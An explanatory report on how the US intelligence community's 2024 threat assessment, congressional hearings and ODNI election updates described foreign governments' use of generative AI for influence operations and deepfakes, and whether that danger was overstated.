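The 2024 assessment mentions generative AI five times. Three mentions concern attempts to sway or silence people, and appear in the China chapter, the Russia chapter and a passage on governments that pursue their critics abroad. The other two are about inventing things, mainly drugs. The agencies also wrote separately about Russian deepfakes. None of this had appeared in Haines's earlier assessments. No sentence in the 2024 text connects AI to that year's US elections, but Haines made that connection when she presented the assessment to Congress in March.

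### What the agencies wrote about each country

The agencies chose quite different wording for each country:

| Subject | AI in influence work | The 2024 US elections |
|---|---|---|
| China | "experimenting with generative AI" | "may attempt to influence" them "at some level" |
| Russia | "may use" generative AI; "is using AI to create deepfakes" | "probably will attempt to affect" them |
| Iran | No mention of AI | "may attempt" influence operations |
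| Governments in general | "likely to exploit" generative AI to repress critics abroad | Not applicable |

ODNI presented China's experiments as a sign of growing sophistication, but did not describe what Chinese operatives had made or who had seen it. In the next sentence, the agencies wrote that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm "reportedly" targeted candidates from both parties before the 2022 midterm elections, but did not say the accounts used AI. Time (2024) reported that the agencies were focused on "China's efforts to manipulate the 2024 presidential election", which is much stronger wording than the assessment's "may attempt".

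The agencies were not quite consistent about Russia's use of AI. In the Russia chapter, they wrote that influence operatives "may use" generative AI to improve their capabilities and reach Western audiences. Fourteen pages later, in the technology section, they stated as fact that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes". They also wrote that Russia was working on fakes that would fool experts, which implies that it could not yet do so reliably.

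Both can be right if Russia was already making deepfakes for places like Ukraine but had not yet aimed many at the West. The agencies added that people "in warzones and unstable political environments" might be among the most valuable targets, which supports that reading. They did not explain why, but a soldier who sees a video of his president ordering a surrender may have little time to check whether it is real.

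The Iran chapter does not mention AI. The agencies wrote that the Iranians behind the threatening messages of 2020 had since developed new techniques combining hacking with influence operations. Those techniques might have included AI, but nothing in the chapter suggests that they did.

The remaining passage comes under "Digital Authoritarianism and Transnational Repression". The agencies wrote that "during the next several years" governments were likely to use more intrusive technologies, "including generative AI", for transnational repression, which means targeting critics or emigrants beyond their borders. In the agencies' analytic standard "likely" means "probably", so this forecast is firmer than the one about Russian operatives and Western audiences.

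The accompanying evidence in the 2024 assessment is about commercial spyware, which can steal information from phones and computers without generative AI. The agencies reported that at least 74 countries had contracted with private companies for such spyware between 2011 and 2023, but they did not say what generative AI would add. A government could use it to fake a compromising photograph of a dissident or imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, but the assessment does not include those examples.

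### How the tools were supposed to help

The written assessment explains very little about how generative AI would improve an influence operation. It mentions better "capabilities and reach" and fakes good enough to deceive specialists. Haines (2024) gave the clearest explanation in *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, which she presented to the Senate on 11 March. She said that states and other groups "no longer need to master a language to create potentially believable false content".

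Generative AI could save foreign influence operations a lot of work. A Russian propagandist posing as a voter in Ohio used to need idiomatic English or a colleague who could write it, and clumsy phrasing could give a fake account away. A language model can write fluent English or Spanish for anyone. One person can also use it to quickly turn a false story into fifty posts that don't look copied from each other.

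Neither the written passages on influence nor Haines's opening statement mentions that gain in speed and cost, but others at the hearing did. The chairman, Mark Warner, warned of misinformation "at an unprecedented speed and scale", according to the transcript in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). Brett Holmgren, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, said that generative AI would lower the barrier for actors with fewer resources.

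The idea that AI would help foreign governments fit messages to particular audiences has less official support. Haines told a House hearing the next day that Russia had aimed "tailored messaging" at specific demographics before the 2022 midterms, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), but she did not say that AI was involved. It is a fairly safe inference that a model could rewrite the same claim for a veteran, a student or a churchgoer with very little effort.

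Even with these gains, a message still has to reach an audience. A fake video, for example, needs accounts, websites or a well-known person to spread it, and that turned out to matter in the autumn.

### Haines's testimony and the senators' questions

Warner had told the hearing that more than 60 countries, with over half the world's population, would vote in 2024. Haines credited him with the figure but spoke of "more than 60 elections". She said the threat from people exploiting these tools was "particularly potent" that year, and repeated the passage almost word for word to the House committee.

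Haines tied generative AI to elections more directly than the written report did. She also included non-state groups, while the report's passages on AI and influence are about governments. Her warning took up only two sentences of a long opening statement. She named no country in it and moved straight on to ransomware.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that leading AI image generators produced election disinformation 41 percent of the time when prompted for it. That figure measures what the tools will make on request and does not show what foreign governments were doing with them. Gillibrand therefore asked all the witnesses whether they had seen any intent by foreign adversaries to use generative AI to deceive American voters.

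None of the officials gave an American example. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, said that the country's main adversaries were taking "a hard look" at AI, but that he was not sure he could say anyone had used it to target voters. William Burns, the CIA director, said that al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. The written assessment does not mention this case.

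Haines cited a March 2022 deepfake that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky asking Ukrainians to lay down their arms, which Zelensky had to rebut himself. She told Gillibrand that the United States had worked with the Ukrainians on the response. The video illustrates well how a deepfake can be aimed at people in a war zone, but it is a weak illustration of the danger to elections. Haines did not claim that it had persuaded anybody. The video appeared ten months before the cut-off for the 2023 assessment, so the agencies already had a prominent example when they left deepfakes out of that edition.

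Gillibrand had also asked how the government would warn the public about such fakes, and she remarked at the end that nobody had described a plan. Warner mentioned a promise by 20 technology companies to label AI-generated material and take down fakes that affected elections, but noted that it was voluntary.

Senator Marco Rubio asked Wray how a different sort of AI, the system that chooses which videos TikTok users see, could affect elections. Wray agreed that, as he understood Chinese law, the Communist Party could order TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to favour or hurt a candidate. Such an operation would need no fabricated content, and Wray thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to detect.

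In the House, Representative Jim Himes called 2024 the first general election "in the era of generative AI". He then asked what foreign interference would look like to an ordinary American, and showed four fake local news sites that The New York Times had linked to Russia. Haines answered at some length without mentioning AI. She described attacks on postal voting, commercial firms acting as go-betweens, and the amplification of real disputes. She said the effects of amplification were especially hard to identify because it mostly worsens existing divisions.

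AI became more prominent in her testimony two months later, at a hearing on the elections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2024) records her listing three trends that made the threat more complex. More foreign actors wanted to influence elections, commercial firms were helping them hide, and new technologies, "particularly generative AI and big data analytics", were increasing the threat. MeriTalk (2024) reported that she also warned of realistic deepfakes targeting candidates. Yet she told the hearing that the government had "never been better prepared".

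Rubio asked at that hearing who would tell voters that a convincing video was fake if it appeared 72 hours before polling day, and why the losing side would believe the announcement. Haines replied that the agencies had a procedure for notifying the targets of a foreign operation, and would go public if that would weaken it. Her answer was partial because the procedure covers who gives the warning but can't make voters trust that official.

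### What foreign governments did with AI in 2024

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024*, published 45 days before the vote, is the best official test of these warnings. The agencies reported that Russia and Iran were using generative AI in their efforts to influence the US election. They said AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of those operations, but that they had so far "not seen it revolutionize such operations".

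Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, including text, images, audio and video. Some of it imitated or was about prominent Americans, and the content was consistent with Moscow's wider effort to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. It spread online to varying degrees.

Iranian operatives had used AI to help write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish, on subjects such as the war in Gaza. The annual assessment had not mentioned this possibility. The operation resembled what Haines had described in March, since a model can write in a second language. CyberScoop also named translation as one of the improvements AI had brought.

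Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, so China's operatives had gone beyond experiments. But the agencies had not seen China use AI to try to influence the outcome of a US election, so the cautious wording "may attempt" was justified.

Some of the Russian fakes that the agencies singled out needed little or no AI. The agencies judged that Russian operatives had staged a video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident, and had altered recordings of Harris's speeches. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributed to Russia a fabricated story that the Democratic vice-presidential candidate had acted illegally earlier in his career. The agencies found signs of manipulation in the material but did not say that it was made with AI. They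 expected more influence efforts before election day, especially social media posts, some of them "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced".

### Whether the danger was overstated

An ODNI official summed up the September findings by calling AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool" and said that "Information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler" (Connecticut Public, 2024). Sean Lyngaas of CNN described the update as a counterpoint to some of the hype from the media and the technology industry.

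There is a fairly good case that people had exaggerated the danger. Foreign governments had generative AI tools and a presidential election to use them on, and they mostly did more of what they already did. Russia could get a damaging video by hiring a woman to lie on camera. If cheap methods work about as well, better fabrication doesn't change much, because an operation is limited by how many people see the lie and believe it.

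To explain the modest results, the agencies wrote that the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being caught, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the content effectively. An official told reporters that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas", according to The Washington Times (2024).

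Those obstacles are also the best reason not to treat 2024 as settling the matter, because two of them can shrink as the technology spreads. A group that runs a capable, freely available model on its own computers does not have to evade a company's restrictions or build a model from scratch. Distribution is harder to solve, since better models do not by themselves bring an audience. "Not yet" was therefore a sensible hedge by the official, who also stressed that AI-assisted influence was "now happening here".

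The September and October updates describe what foreign actors made, but give no figures for how many people saw it or changed their minds. They also cover only operations the agencies had detected, so they might omit a very convincing fake. That possibility is a reason to be less confident in the reassuring view, but it isn't evidence that an undetected operation succeeded. Judging by what ODNI published, Haines was right in March that foreign actors would use these tools, but it is much less clear whether the tools made the threat to elections "particularly potent".

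### Disinformation in the 2025 and 2026 assessments

AI-made disinformation received less attention in the assessments after Haines left. Defense One noted that the 2025 edition mentioned Russian deepfakes without describing their purpose or consequences. It later reported that neither the 2026 assessment nor the Senate hearing on it contained any "meaningful mention" of AI's role in election interference or disinformation. The 2026 assessment's passages on Russia and Iran, the two countries that ODNI had caught using generative AI to influence the 2024 election, do not mention AI.

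Defense One reported no official reason for the omission. It described the change alongside a wider retreat, in which the Trump administration and the Republican Party had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, pushed universities to end monitoring programmes and closed a State Department office that worked on the problem. This retreat may well explain the omission, but the article quotes nobody who says so. The electoral calendar is a weak explanation, because US midterm elections were due that November.
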